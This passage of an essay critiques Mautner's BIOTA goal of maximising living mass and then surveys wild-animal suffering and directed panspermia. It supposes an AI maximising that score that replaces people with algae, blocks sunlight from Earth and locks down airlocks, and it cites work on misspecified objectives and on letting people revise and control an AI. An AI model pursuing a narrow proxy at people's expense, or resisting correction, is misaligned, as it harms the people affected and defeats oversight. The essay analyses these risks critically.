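6 × 10²⁰ kg × 5 × 10⁹ years = 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years.

Life on Earth has managed about 10²⁴ so far.

Mautner also estimates how many people this mass could support. The Earth has roughly 100,000 kg of living things per person, and at that rate the asteroids could support 6 × 10¹⁵ people, more than 700,000 times the present population. (Mautner says 100,000 times, which seems to be a slip.) He expects these people to live at a high standard.

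He does not calculate how much of this world's living mass would be human. At 50 kg each, its 6 × 10¹⁵ people would weigh 3 × 10¹⁷ kg, or 0.05% of the total. Replacing them all with an equal mass of algae would leave the score at exactly 3 × 10³⁰, so by this objective the solar system would be no worse without any people.

A maximiser might even prefer algae to people. In the data Mautner uses, dry mammal tissue contains 128 grams of nitrogen per kilogram, and dry brown algae only 15. As long as nitrogen is the scarce ingredient, the nitrogen in one person could make more than eight times her dry weight in algae. But algae need more potassium than people do, so potassium would eventually run short instead.

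People score higher than bacteria when energy is scarce. Mautner estimates that a human body uses about 2 watts per kilogram and bacteria about 200, so a watt of power sustains a hundred times more human mass than bacterial mass. But a tortoise uses less power per kilogram than a person, so the AI would choose tortoises over people, and it would look for the slowest metabolism that still counted as living.

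Energy could well become the limit. Mautner allows 1,000 watts per kilogram of living mass, so the Sun's entire output could support 4 × 10²³ kg. The comets contain enough nutrients for about fifteen times as much. An AI that had reached the comets would therefore be short of sunlight and would have an incentive to capture all of it. Mautner discusses doing this with a Dyson sphere, a vast set of collectors surrounding the Sun. An AI building one to maximise BIOTA would have no reason to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, unless organisms here made better use of the light than organisms elsewhere.

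All these quantities are very uncertain. When Mautner counts only the nutrients that dissolve in water, the asteroids yield about 10¹⁸ kg of life, 600 times less than before. In his 2005 paper, he assumes that a person needs only 1,000 kg of supporting life, which would raise the human share to 5%. But the swap with algae works at any of these values, because a kilogram of person and a kilogram of algae always count the same.

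### Large and brief, or small and lasting

The figure of 3 × 10³⁰ is correct only if nothing is ever lost. In practice, air leaks out of space habitats and minerals lock nutrients away. Mautner considers a very efficient civilisation that loses one part in ten thousand of its living mass each year. Each kilogram then contributes 10,000 kilogram-years in total, whether the civilisation makes it early or late. The total score is the mass ever created divided by the yearly rate of loss, or 6 × 10²⁴ for the asteroids.

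The civilisation can get this BIOTA score by using up the asteroids in very different ways. It could turn all of them into living things almost at once, starting with 6 × 10²⁰ kg of life that would dwindle until the last bacterium died a little over 800,000 years later. Or it could use them gradually, keeping about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg alive for the whole five billion years. At 100,000 kg per person, the first plan would start with six thousand trillion people, while the second would support a steady population of 12 billion.

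The same thing happens at the scale of the galaxy. Mautner (2004) calculates in *Seeding the Universe with Life* that turning all the galaxy's ordinary matter into life, and burning some of it for energy, would give 3 × 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years. The score is the same whether life uses up the galaxy in less than four billion years or consists of about six billion people at a time for 10³⁷ years.

Most people would care a great deal which of these happened, and Mautner thinks it preferable for life to exist as long as possible. That preference is sensible, but it isn't part of the formula. Adding it as a tie-breaker would achieve very little, because a tie-breaker matters only when two plans score exactly the same. If the quick plan scored a single kilogram-year more, a maximiser would choose it even though life would end billions of years sooner. To prevent that, someone would have to decide how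 many kilogram-years an extra year of life's existence is worth, which would give the AI a different objective.

Exact ties would be rare anyway, because the AI would have to act on forecasts. If it thought a disaster might make space uninhabitable, it would have a reason to create as much life as possible beforehand. Mautner notes that rapid use could suit a universe that was going to become uninhabitable in a few billion years. If the AI expected to find ways of reducing losses, it would have a reason to save the asteroids for later. Halving the rate of loss doubles the score, so the AI would also be very strict about leaks. Settlers who wanted to go outside for a walk would lower the score, because opening the airlock lets air escape.

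Mautner points out that if losses could be eliminated altogether, a single bacterium living forever would have an infinite score. A galaxy full of life that also lasted forever would score no higher. He avoids this result by arguing that living things always waste some matter and energy. This is probably true, but it means that the formula gives sensible rankings only because perfect recycling is impossible.

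### Counting something else

Living mass may be a bad measure. An obvious alternative is the number of living things, which Korecki uses in one of his definitions of harm to the biosphere. Mautner puts the mass of a bacterium at 10⁻¹⁵ kg, so the matter in one 50 kg person could make 5 × 10¹⁶ bacteria. An AI maximising this number would fill the available space with microbes, then try to breed smaller ones so that the same matter could make more of them.

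The number of species seems much closer to what conservationists want, but an AI could keep that number high just by storing tissue, if a species counts as surviving when its tissue does. Mautner proposes storing samples from endangered species in permanently shaded craters near the Moon's poles, so that people could clone the animals and plants later. He calculates that samples from a million species would fit into a payload of 2,000 kg, about the weight of a large car. The samples would be a good backup in case species die out. For an AI that had to keep as many species as possible, storing them would also take the fewest resources of any way to meet the goal, and it would free the forests for other uses.

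Requiring living populations would rule out the vault, but the AI could still manufacture species. It could take a beetle, alter its genes until it no longer bred with the original stock, and repeat this a million times. Each new beetle species would add as much to the score as the blue whale. Counting genetic differences instead of species would make near-copies less valuable, but the AI could then pad genomes with long stretches of DNA that did nothing.

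Stability has a different problem, which is that living things keep changing. Suppose the AI measures stability by how little each species' population varies from year to year. It would shoot deer after a mild winter and feed them after a hard one. It would stop beavers from damming streams, because a new pond drowns some plants and attracts others. The highest score would go to a place where nothing was born, died, moved or evolved, which the AI could achieve most easily by freezing everything there. An ecologist might prefer to measure how quickly an ecosystem recovers from damage, but then pond scum, which can grow back in weeks, would score higher than a rainforest, which takes centuries.

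### Why omitted features fall

The AI in these examples gets rid of people, whales or beavers because they use something that would raise its score if used elsewhere, not out of hostility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features draw on limited resources, so once the resources are fully used, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a minimum level. The person gives an AI an objective that includes only some of the features, and the AI keeps improving its score until it can improve it no further.

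Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its minimum possible value. Suppose an omitted feature is still above its minimum. The AI can reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature the objective includes. This raises the AI's score, so the world had not yet reached its final state.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The same numbers can apply to a life-centred AI if the features are living mass, variety of species, human wellbeing and people's freedom to run their own lives. Suppose the AI's objective counts only living mass, no feature can fall below zero,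 and the other three share the remaining resources equally.

| Living mass | Each of the other three features | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 9.9 | 0.8 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the AI makes the world better. A planet with very little life gains forests, and the total rises from 18.2 to 20, so anyone judging the objective at this stage would call it a success. But the AI's score keeps rising to the bottom of the table, where living mass is twice the level that gave the highest total, and the total has halved. The end of the process is especially wasteful, because raising living mass by 0.1, from 9.9 to 10, takes away 2.4 from everything else.

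Adding features to the objective helps only up to a point. If the objective counts any two of the four equally, each of those rises to about 7.1, the other two fall to zero, and the total is 14.1. If it counts three, the total is 17.3, but the fourth still falls to zero. That is a serious loss if the fourth feature is people's freedom, even though the loss in the total looks fairly small.

How bad the result gets depends on the floor. With a floor of zero, the total in this example cannot drop below 10. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be as large as you like if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This second theorem also requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. That usually holds when extra amounts of a feature become less valuable or take more resources to produce. Wellbeing is a worrying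 feature to leave out because a life can be much worse than no life, and the created animals might suffer too.

The weakest assumption is that the features always compete. Some help each other, as bees help an orchard. If people helped to increase living mass, an AI maximising it would look after them. Mautner relies on something like this when he writes that only humans can secure the future of life. That may be true today, but an advanced AI could presumably build habitats and launch spacecraft without human help. It would then have no reason to protect people, whose only value to it would be as 50 kg of nitrogen-rich tissue each.

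The theorem also assumes that the AI keeps going until it can't raise its score any further. A weaker system, or one that people switched off in time, might stop near the top of the table and do more good than harm. So the theorem shows that raising the score on an incomplete goal pushes the world towards ruin, whatever method the AI uses, but not that every AI with such a goal will get that far.

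Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two safeguards. One is to make the AI hold constant every feature that its objective omits, so that any gain in its score is a real gain, though they admit this is difficult when nobody has a full list of the features. The other is to let people revise the objective as the world changes. For this to work, the AI must act slowly enough for people to react and must not interfere with their control. A fixed formula for the whole lifetime of the universe has neither safeguard.

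*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats it as unrealistic to expect designers to write down everything that matters, and argues that gaps in an AI's objective are a fundamental problem rather than just poor engineering. It compares them with gaps in contracts between people. A gardener whose contract tells him to grow as many vegetables as possible will not dig up the neighbour's lawn, even if the contract never mentions lawns, because he knows that other people would consider it wrong. The paper argues that AI systems need some way to count such disapproval against an action, but BIOTA has no term for it.

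### Quality and conscious life

Mautner does not want a solar system of algae. Just before introducing BIOTA, he writes that the quality of future life matters too, and that we may wish to maximise conscious life in particular. In his book, he also praises happiness, justice and peace, and calls for a greater diversity of species.

B(*t*) measures only mass, so a kilogram of contented person, a kilogram of miserable person and a kilogram of moss all count equally. Mautner conceded in 2014 that the measure "does not account for the quality of life", and replied that a fraction of the biomass can support intelligent beings. That is possible, but the formula gives the AI no reason to include that fraction.

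Mautner uses BIOTA as a goal as well as a measurement, which undermines a better defence of it, that it was only ever meant as a measurement. Living mass is a good quantity for a chemist estimating how much life the asteroids could support. But in the 2009 footnote Mautner describes the objective as maximising BIOTA, and he had already written in 2005 that humans share a purpose to maximise it.

Mautner's wider ethics does not fully make up for what the formula leaves out, either. The book says that healthy pleasure and happiness are good because they serve life, and that a human life has value according to its contribution to the human purpose of propagating life. Happiness therefore matters at least partly as a means to more life, and it is not clear whether Mautner would choose a happy population over an unhappy one that spread life faster. The book also calls it evil to deny people healthy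 happiness, which suggests that he would favour the happy population, but it gives no way to weigh that evil against the extra life.

Mautner sometimes counts human-years instead, the number of people alive multiplied by how long they live. Maximising human-years would rule out replacing everyone with algae, but forests, crops and other animals would count only if they kept people alive. Mautner calculates that if people could support themselves without other organisms, perhaps by photosynthesis, the asteroids' nitrogen would be enough for 6 × 10¹⁸ people at 50 kg each, a thousand times more than before. Smaller people would raise the score further because the same nitrogen would be enough for more of them. The highest-scoring world would then contain only humans, even though the goal began with the kinship of all living things.

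## Estimating the suffering in the living worlds it would create

As far as anyone knows, algae can't feel, so a solar system full of them would contain no suffering. But when energy is scarcer than nitrogen, BIOTA's formula can instead favour tortoises, which probably can feel. People who want to spread life usually picture ecosystems like Earth's, or microbes that evolve into them over billions of years. Those ecosystems would contain animals that can suffer, and BIOTA scores an animal in pain the same as a contented one.

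Wild-animal suffering is the pain and distress of animals living outside human control, from hunger, disease, predation and early death. The philosopher Gary O'Brien (2024) makes a deliberately low estimate of it. He assumes that ten trillion animals die each year, each after one minute of net suffering (suffering minus enjoyment), which adds up to 19 million years of suffering every year. (He gives 18.2 million, a small arithmetic error.) If the asteroids held 600,000 times as much life as Earth, as Mautner estimates they could, the same mix of species would add about 11 trillion years of suffering every year.

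The estimate of net suffering depends heavily on whether a typical animal suffers more than it enjoys its life. If enjoyment is greater, the same multiplication gives trillions of years of happiness, which would be an argument for spreading life.

### Why most wild animals die young

A trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000, according to figures quoted by Horta (2010) in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*. If a population is neither growing nor shrinking, two offspring per pair survive to breed on average. So even if a pair of bullfrogs breeds only once, 5,998 to 19,998 of its eggs never become breeding adults. Lifetime totals are higher. Sagoff, in *Mark Sagoff on nature inflicted death of animals*, puts them at 20,000 young for a trout and a million or more for a cod. Even a lioness, who has perhaps 20 cubs in her life, loses about 18 of them before they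 breed.

Biologists call species that produce many young and invest little in each one r-selected, and species that raise a few with care K-selected. The letters come from a standard equation for population growth,

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the number of animals, *r* is how fast they multiply when they have plenty of room, and *K* is the number their habitat can support. Once *N* reaches *K*, the population stops growing, however many eggs the animals lay.

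The equation also implies that a richer habitat does not save the young for long. If an AI doubled the food in a pond, *K* would rise, and for a few years more tadpoles would survive. Once the frogs reached the new limit, all but two of each pair's young would die, as before. About twice as many pairs would be breeding, so the number of early deaths would also roughly double.

The division into two types is a simplification, as Horta admits, because many species combine the two strategies. But most fish, amphibians and invertebrates are near the r-selected end, and they vastly outnumber mammals and birds. A newly hatched fish that gets eaten within days is therefore a much more typical wild animal than the elephants and tigers that people imagine.

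### What the egg counts leave out

Egg counts can be used to estimate how many animals die young, but an early death is not necessarily painful. To estimate suffering, one also has to know when young animals begin to feel, how bad their deaths are, and how good life is for the survivors.

Many eggs die before they contain anything that could feel. Reducing Suffering's online calculator, *Estimating aggregate wild animal suffering from reproductive age and births per female*, counts suffering only in animals that have hatched. But hatching may not be the right point to start. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, report that sentience may begin at any time from before hatching to several months after birth, depending on the species. If it begins late in cod, for example, nearly all cod die without ever having felt anything.

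Horta tries to allow for this doubt in a calculation about the cod in the Gulf of Maine. He supposes that there are a million adults, each laying two million eggs. Each egg has a one in ten chance of becoming a young fish, there is a one in ten chance that young cod can feel, and each one suffers for only ten seconds before it dies. Every spawning season then produces an expected 200 billion seconds of suffering, or about 6,300 years. (Only females lay eggs, so it should be about half that.)

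This is a lot of suffering for one species in one gulf, but Horta doesn't weigh any enjoyment against it. A million adult cod together live a million cod-years every year, and they may enjoy some of that time.

Browning and Veit do the sum with both sides included. On the same assumptions, one pair's two million eggs lead to 200,000 seconds of suffering, or 2.3 days. Two of the offspring survive and live for 16 years each, which is 11,680 days in total. Suppose that the young die in the worst possible agony, which scores 100, and that the survivors' lives are barely pleasant, scoring 0.1. The suffering comes to 231 and the pleasure to 1,168, so pleasure wins by about five to one. (Browning and Veit say more than eight to one, which does not follow from their inputs.)

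Small changes to the assumptions would reverse this result. Suffering outweighs pleasure if each young fish suffers for a minute rather than ten seconds, or if the mother spawns six times in her life, because the calculation compares a single spawning with two whole lifetimes. If the survivors' lives score 1 rather than 0.1, pleasure outweighs suffering by fifty to one. Nobody has measured any of these scores in a cod. But the example shows that the total could be good even if most animals had bad lives, because the survivors live so much longer than the rest. Pessimists often miss this logical point.

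### Ng's model and its correction

For many years there seemed to be a more general argument that suffering must outweigh enjoyment. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) tried to derive this from evolution in *Towards Welfare Biology*, which proposed a science of wild animal welfare. He assumed that enjoyment evolved to reward behaviour that helps an animal reproduce, and suffering to punish behaviour that doesn't. Both must use some of the animal's resources, or evolution would have produced them without limit. He also assumed that each extra unit of resources produces less extra feeling, and that enjoyment and suffering take about the same resources to produce.

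Suppose *n* animals fail to reproduce for every one that succeeds. Call the cost of one success's enjoyment *E* and the cost of one failure's suffering *S*, and let *f* turn a cost into a strength of feeling. In the model, evolution makes

*f*(*E*) + *f*(*S*)

as large as possible while keeping *E* + *nS* within a fixed budget. Since failures are common, making each of them painful is expensive, so evolution spends less on each failure than on each success. But there are *n* failures, and Ng concluded that their total suffering, *n* × *f*(*S*), must exceed the enjoyment of the one that succeeds.

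Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, found an error in this reasoning. Diminishing returns are not enough to give the result. When the budget is divided in the best way, the last bit spent on *S* must add *n* times as much feeling as the last bit spent on *E*, or *f*′(*S*) = *n* × *f*′(*E*). Using this to replace *n*, total suffering is greater than total enjoyment only if

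*f*(*S*) × *f*′(*S*) > *f*(*E*) × *f*′(*E*).

For this to be true in general, the square of *f* has to show diminishing returns, not just *f* itself.

Simple cases make that condition clearer. If feeling grows with the square root of the resources an animal spends producing it, total suffering and enjoyment are equal, whatever the death rate. If feeling grows more slowly, such as with the cube root, suffering exceeds enjoyment. If it grows faster than the square root but still with diminishing returns, enjoyment exceeds suffering. Nobody knows which of these relationships holds in an animal such as a frog.

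Groff and Ng therefore withdrew the general conclusion, and their model does not settle whether suffering or enjoyment prevails. They also tried a logarithmic version of *f*, in which a higher death rate means that more animals suffer but each suffers less. This is because feelings use up resources, so natural selection favours weaker suffering when more animals would experience it. Average welfare can therefore go up or down as more of the young die. In this version, the balance leans more towards suffering in species with more intense experiences.

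The correction removes an argument for pessimism but does not support optimism. Groff notes in a talk with the same title that the correction does not directly challenge the simpler worry that most young animals die soon after birth. It does make older agreement on the subject weaker evidence than it seems. Groff observes in a blog post, *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), that writers often cite several sources for the claim that suffering dominates, all of which cite Ng's paper.

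The corrected model is not much of a guide to real animals either. Michelle Graham, a researcher who responded to Groff's talk, pointed out that evolution rarely produces the best design because it modifies what earlier generations left behind, as with the human spine. She also pointed out that most ants never reproduce, so failing to reproduce can't be the same as having a bad life.

### How good or bad wild lives are

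With no general proof available, the dispute is about what animals' lives and deaths are like. Brian Tomasik, who has long written about wild-animal suffering, thinks that most of these lives contain more bad than good. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, he argues that almost all the happiness and suffering in nature is in small animals such as minnows and insects, so his case does not depend on whether larger animals such as gazelles have good lives.

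The adults of these species often live for only weeks or months, which makes it harder for the survivors' pleasure to outweigh the suffering of the dying young, as it did for cod. If an insect's 200 eggs all hatch and two of the offspring survive, each might live for a month. With the same scores for pain and pleasure as in the cod example, and no discount for doubts about sentience, suffering would outweigh pleasure if each of the dying young suffered for more than about 26 seconds, compared with about 50 seconds for cod. The balance is less favourable for the insects, but pleasure could still outweigh suffering, depending on scores that nobody has measured.

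Browning and Veit think pessimists exaggerate the pain of dying. Most predators kill quickly, because prey that is still alive may escape. Badly injured animals may also feel less pain than an onlooker would expect. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling dreamy in a lion's grip and noticed his injuries only afterwards. In experiments, rats that had been exposed to a cat became less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids reversed the effect. This makes evolutionary sense, since pain is useful when it makes an animal rest a wounded leg but unhelpful when the animal is fleeing a predator.

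Browning and Veit also argue that pessimists list the miseries of wild animals in detail but hardly mention their pleasures. Animals enjoy eating when they are hungry and curling up in a warm den when they are cold, and young animals play. Opioids in birds' brains suggest that they find singing pleasant in itself. Just being alive may feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys existing has more reason to keep itself alive. Prey animals feed in different places when predators are around, but they could do this out of caution rather than constant terror, since chronic stress would damage their health.

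Most of this is convincing for a rat or a sparrow, but less so for the animals that determine the total. A newly hatched cod has no den and does not play with its siblings, and we can infer little about a slowly starving tadpole from the evidence about rats and cats. Browning and Veit say that deaths from hunger and disease can last for weeks, though they expect the pain to be less intense.

Their best argument about the very young is that a brain capable of suffering takes a lot of resources. If luck mostly decides which hatchlings live, suffering would not help them survive, so evolution may not have given them much capacity for it. A commenter on the forum post *Most animals have bad lives* adds that insects that live too briefly to learn from pain would gain little from strong pain, while strong rewards would help the few that have a chance to breed.

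But evolutionary reasoning can support the pessimists just as easily. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a recent paper, cites evidence that punishment generally guides behaviour better than reward. It also suggests that missing a reward is frustrating, while avoiding a punishment gives hardly any pleasure. On this view, pain is common because it is a simple and effective way to keep animals away from danger, and evolution would favour it on other worlds too.

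Horta thinks that so many more animals die in infancy than survive that suffering outweighs happiness, even allowing for reasonable doubts about whether the young are sentient or how long they suffer. The cod example shows that this conclusion is hasty. Browning and Veit are more optimistic, but they accept that without better data both sides are "merely trading intuitions". Nobody has good grounds for confidence that the total is positive or negative, so anyone judging a life-spreading goal that would multiply it by hundreds of thousands can't know whether that would be good or bad.

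### What creators owe to animals on a seeded planet

Directed panspermia means deliberately sending organisms to lifeless planets so that life takes hold there. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (O'Brien, 2022) argues against it on two grounds: how much suffering would result and what creators owe to the beings they create.

O'Brien begins by asking whom such a mission would benefit. Complex life would take so long to evolve from the microbes that the people who sent them would almost certainly never see it, so they would have to justify the mission by some value other than human wellbeing. If sentient animals evolve, their welfare is an obvious consideration, and he thinks there are strong reasons to expect the overall value to be negative.

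O'Brien's reason is that the causes of suffering on Earth are not particular to Earth. His 2024 paper lists the main ones as scarcity, antagonism such as predation, and reproductive strategies that produce far more young than can survive. Natural selection leads to all of these. Organisms that leave more offspring become more common until they run short of food, and some do well by eating others. If life on another planet evolved the same way, we would expect the same results. The suffering would also last, since sentient animals have survived on Earth for about half a billion years, through several mass extinctions. If they lasted a billion years on one seeded planet, O'Brien's low estimate would give 19 quadrillion years of suffering, more than a million times his estimate of what animals used for food endure in a year.

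The mechanism is a good reason to predict early death on any planet where life evolves, since a population that produces too many young has to lose the excess. It is a weaker reason to predict that suffering would outweigh enjoyment, because that depends on when the young begin to feel and how the survivors live. Someone who agrees with Browning and Veit could accept everything O'Brien says about natural selection and still expect more enjoyment than suffering on a seeded planet.

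O'Brien's argument from duty does not depend on whether pleasure outweighs pain. It draws on the ethics of having children. Parents who conceive a child while planning to abandon her do something wrong, even if her life happens to contain slightly more pleasure than pain. According to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, O'Brien holds that creators owe their creations a reasonable chance of flourishing. People who launch a capsule of microbes can't provide this, because they will be dead long before any animals exist to look after, and if those animals have as many young as bullfrogs do, nearly all of them will die as infants.

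Because creators would owe this duty to each animal separately, the pleasures of the two cod that survive don't offset the harm to the thousands of young that die. This makes the argument much harder to answer with the kind of sum Browning and Veit use.

If the senders of a panspermia mission can take credit for the forests and birdsong of the world they seed, they should probably take some responsibility for its famines too, even billions of years later. One may doubt that a duty like a parent's can last that long, since a sailor who leaves a pair of rabbits on an island is hardly the parent of every rabbit born there a century later. But the sailor may not have wanted any more rabbits, whereas the whole purpose of the mission is to create a living world.

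### Three arguments for creating wild ecosystems

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy their lives. It discusses planetary ecosynthesis, which means making another planet habitable by building a biosphere there. The paper considers three arguments that creating wild animals would be in their own interest, or at least acceptable for their sake, and rejects them all.

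One objection to worrying about wild-animal suffering is that it leads to an absurd conclusion. If suffering is a reason not to create wildlife on Mars, it also seems to be a reason to destroy wildlife on Earth, for example by felling forests. The paper calls this the logger argument and answers that refusing to create a being is different from killing one. People can think it wrong to conceive a child and abandon her without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. Most wild animals also seem to want to avoid death, and living in a world without them might make people more callous.

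This is a good answer for people who accept a rule against killing, but it gives no protection from a maximiser. An AI that aimed to minimise wild-animal suffering would compare a forest with a car park only by the suffering in each, so if wild lives were bad on balance, it would have a reason to prefer the car park. The logger argument therefore matters to anyone who hopes to fix a life-maximising goal by replacing it with a suffering-minimising one.

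Another argument is that nature contains more pleasure than suffering, and that this is enough to justify creating more of it. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* objects that a surplus of pleasure is too low a standard. Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas describes a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and many readers think nobody should build such a city, however happy everyone else is. The standard is also vague about how to weigh pleasure against suffering. One person may think that a turtle's enjoyment of her meals makes up for the early deaths of her siblings, while another may think that no amount of pleasure makes up for burning alive in a wildfire. Nobody has shown, either, that nature does contain more pleasure than suffering.

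The paper's best point against this argument is that people who seed a planet probably can't undo it, especially if they have chosen the hardiest organisms they could find, while people who hold off can still seed it later. When nobody knows whether the result would be good or bad, that is a strong reason to wait, though it would be weaker if waiting carried a serious risk of losing the chance altogether.

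The remaining argument rests on a value other than suffering, such as the worth of life or ecosystems in themselves. Supporters of Mautner's goal are most likely to use this argument because biocentric theories support directed panspermia, as Soryl and Sandberg (2025) note in *To seed or not to seed*. The paper calls it presumptuous and uncompassionate to decide that an animal should exist in pain for a reason unrelated to how its life feels. It also quotes the philosopher Oskari Sivula, who thinks it could be reckless to risk creating vast amounts of a known evil for a merely plausible good.

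Sivula's point has some force even for people who lean towards biocentrism, because they can be more certain that agony is bad than that moss is valuable. But the paper's reply only partly answers a convinced biocentrist. It shows that an ecosystem's value does not make existence good for the animals in it, which a biocentrist need not claim. She can say that the living world is good even though it harms the animals in it, but the view seems less attractive when stated that way.

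The paper's reasoning also counts against creating new wild ecosystems on Earth, whether in deserts, near the poles or in lifeless parts of the sea. Some readers will think this shows that the argument proves too much, while others will accept it because few people advocate planting forests in places like Antarctica.

### Whether a superintelligence would remove the suffering

A defender of life-spreading goals can reply that these worries all assume ecosystems like ours, and that a superintelligence could design better ones. O'Brien hopes something like this may be possible one day. He thinks the ultimate causes of wild-animal suffering are genetic, so ending it would probably require editing wild animals' genes, with technology and knowledge that are likely decades away. Even a slim chance of success would be worth a great deal, given how long the suffering could otherwise continue.

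Delon and Purves (2018), in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, examine two proposals to reduce suffering by gene editing. They accept that suffering is a reason to intervene, but argue that nobody has grounds to predict that a large intervention would reduce suffering rather than make it worse, because of the nature of ecosystems.

Suppose biologists edited bullfrogs to lay 20 eggs instead of 20,000. Far fewer tadpoles would die, but the fish that used to eat them might starve, and the algae they used to graze might feed a surge of snails, which would have thousands of young that die early too. Browning and Veit add that an intervention could remove pleasures its designers had not noticed. They still favour small, well-understood measures, such as vaccinating animals and feeding them in hard times. But a population with more food may simply grow until it runs short again.

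Delon and Purves make a strong case about what people can do now, but a weaker one about superintelligence. They say that to justify intervening, people need models that predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystem function and animals' wellbeing. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to build such models. It would also have an easier job on a lifeless planet than reformers have on Earth, because it could begin with a few species, see how they fared, and leave out any that caused trouble. So a superintelligence might be able to create an ecosystem with very little suffering.

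A life-maximising AI would have a reason to do this only where suffering lowered its score. Similarly, a farmer who is paid by weight has a financial reason to treat an illness that stops his pigs from growing, but not a painful one that leaves their weight unchanged. An AI maximising BIOTA would prevent diseases and famines that reduced the total living mass, but ignore pain that did not. If relieving that pain used any resources that could have gone into living tissue, the AI would have a reason not to relieve it. Pain also keeps animals from injuring themselves, so an AI that removed it would have to design something else that protected them as well without using more resources.

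Some suffering might disappear by accident. Foxes burn most of the energy in the rabbits they eat, so an AI short of energy would probably do without foxes, and they would no longer kill rabbits. If it then filled the space with tortoises, they might live peacefully or in chronic pain, depending on which kind of tortoise needed the least energy to keep alive.

Other life-centred goals would discourage redesign. Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat from the inside. An AI told to preserve every species would have to keep those wasps. An AI told to keep ecosystems as they are would have to preserve predation, parasites and hunger. Taylor's rule of non-interference would also forbid an AI to intervene.

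Mautner wants future life to go well, partly because happy conscious beings may be more motivated to create further life, as Tomasik (2014) notes in an essay on spreading animals into space. This gives people a reason to look after each other if they are the ones spreading life, but an AI built with that goal would not need the extra motivation. The reason also doesn't extend to animals such as tadpoles, which no one expects to help spread life.

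A superintelligence could at least remove the practical obstacle in O'Brien's argument from duty because, unlike the senders of a microbe capsule, it could look after the animals for millions of years. But a goal that counts only living mass would not require it to. To give the AI a reason, its designers would have to include the animals' welfare in its objective and decide how many days of mild pleasure make up for ten seconds of agony.

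## Deciding whether life should be sent to other planets

Directed panspermia, the seeding of lifeless planets, is the clearest test of whether anyone has a duty to multiply life, because it does nothing for the people who pay for it. A greenhouse on Mars would feed settlers, but no one would benefit from a capsule of microbes that reached another star a thousand years from now.

### How it would work

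Mautner and Gregory Matloff proposed seeding nearby solar systems in the late 1970s. Mautner suggests using solar sails, pushed by light, to carry capsules of microbes to nearby stars or to clusters of new stars. He would add hardy plant spores and the cysts of microscopic animals to give evolution a head start. He thinks that seeding a few hundred solar systems would secure life and leave hundreds of billions of stars for scientists to explore. This limit is sensible, but nothing in his panbiotic ethics justifies it.

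The physicist Claudius Gros has a more elaborate plan, which he calls the Genesis project. *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) proposes seeding planets that stay habitable for too short a time to develop complex life unaided. Life on Earth took about a billion years to produce modern bacteria, and roughly another billion to produce the complex cells that make up all plants and animals. A planet habitable for only a billion years might never develop such cells. Gros would send a robotic craft with a gene laboratory and a database of genomes. The craft would build suitable microbes on arrival and drop them from orbit in tiny capsules, perhaps over several centuries. He estimates that this could let the planet skip about three billion years of evolution.

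The craft can travel slowly because nobody is waiting for the results. Probes weighing a few grams might reach a fifth of the speed of light, but they could not stop at their destination. *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (Gros, 2019) proposes craft of several tonnes travelling at 1,000 km per second, or one three-hundredth of the speed of light. At that speed, the trip to the nearest star would take about 1,300 years. A superconducting loop with a radius of 50 km would create a magnetic field that pushes against the thin gas between the stars and gradually brakes the craft.

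Some versions of the mission would be much cheaper. According to the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg think one kilogram of freeze-dried spores would be enough, and that a simple latch that opens when it warms up could release them near a star without electronics. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects that small nations and wealthy individuals will soon be able to afford a mission.

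### The argument for a duty to seed

Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, sets out the favourable case in four premises:

1. Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life in a new solar system could last much longer.
2. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better that life exists than that it does not.
3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
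4. Existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, threaten the chance to seed other planets.

He concludes that humanity has a prima facie duty to spread life to other solar systems, meaning a duty that holds unless something more important overrides it.

The first premise is fairly safe, since some small red stars will shine for trillions of years. To support the second, Sivula adapts the story of the last person alive. She knows that every other living thing will die painlessly soon after her, and that with a fair amount of effort she could save some fragments of life, but she doesn't bother. He thinks most people would say she did something wrong, although no human being is left for her to harm.

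This intuition supports saving life more than it supports multiplying it. If she had saved one jar of spores that was sure to survive, few people would blame her for not filling a thousand. Sivula also compares seeding to moving rare plants off an island before a volcano buries it. Conservationists already do something similar with the Florida torreya, a conifer they have planted further north because of climate change. But they are rescuing the torreya itself, while microbes on another planet would preserve only the basic machinery of life, and their descendants would probably look nothing like a torreya.

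The third premise is only that life may be rare. Sivula argues that even a small chance of this is enough reason to launch, provided it isn't trivially small, because the gain from giving life billions of extra years would be so large. By the same reasoning, a small chance of enormous harm is a reason not to launch.

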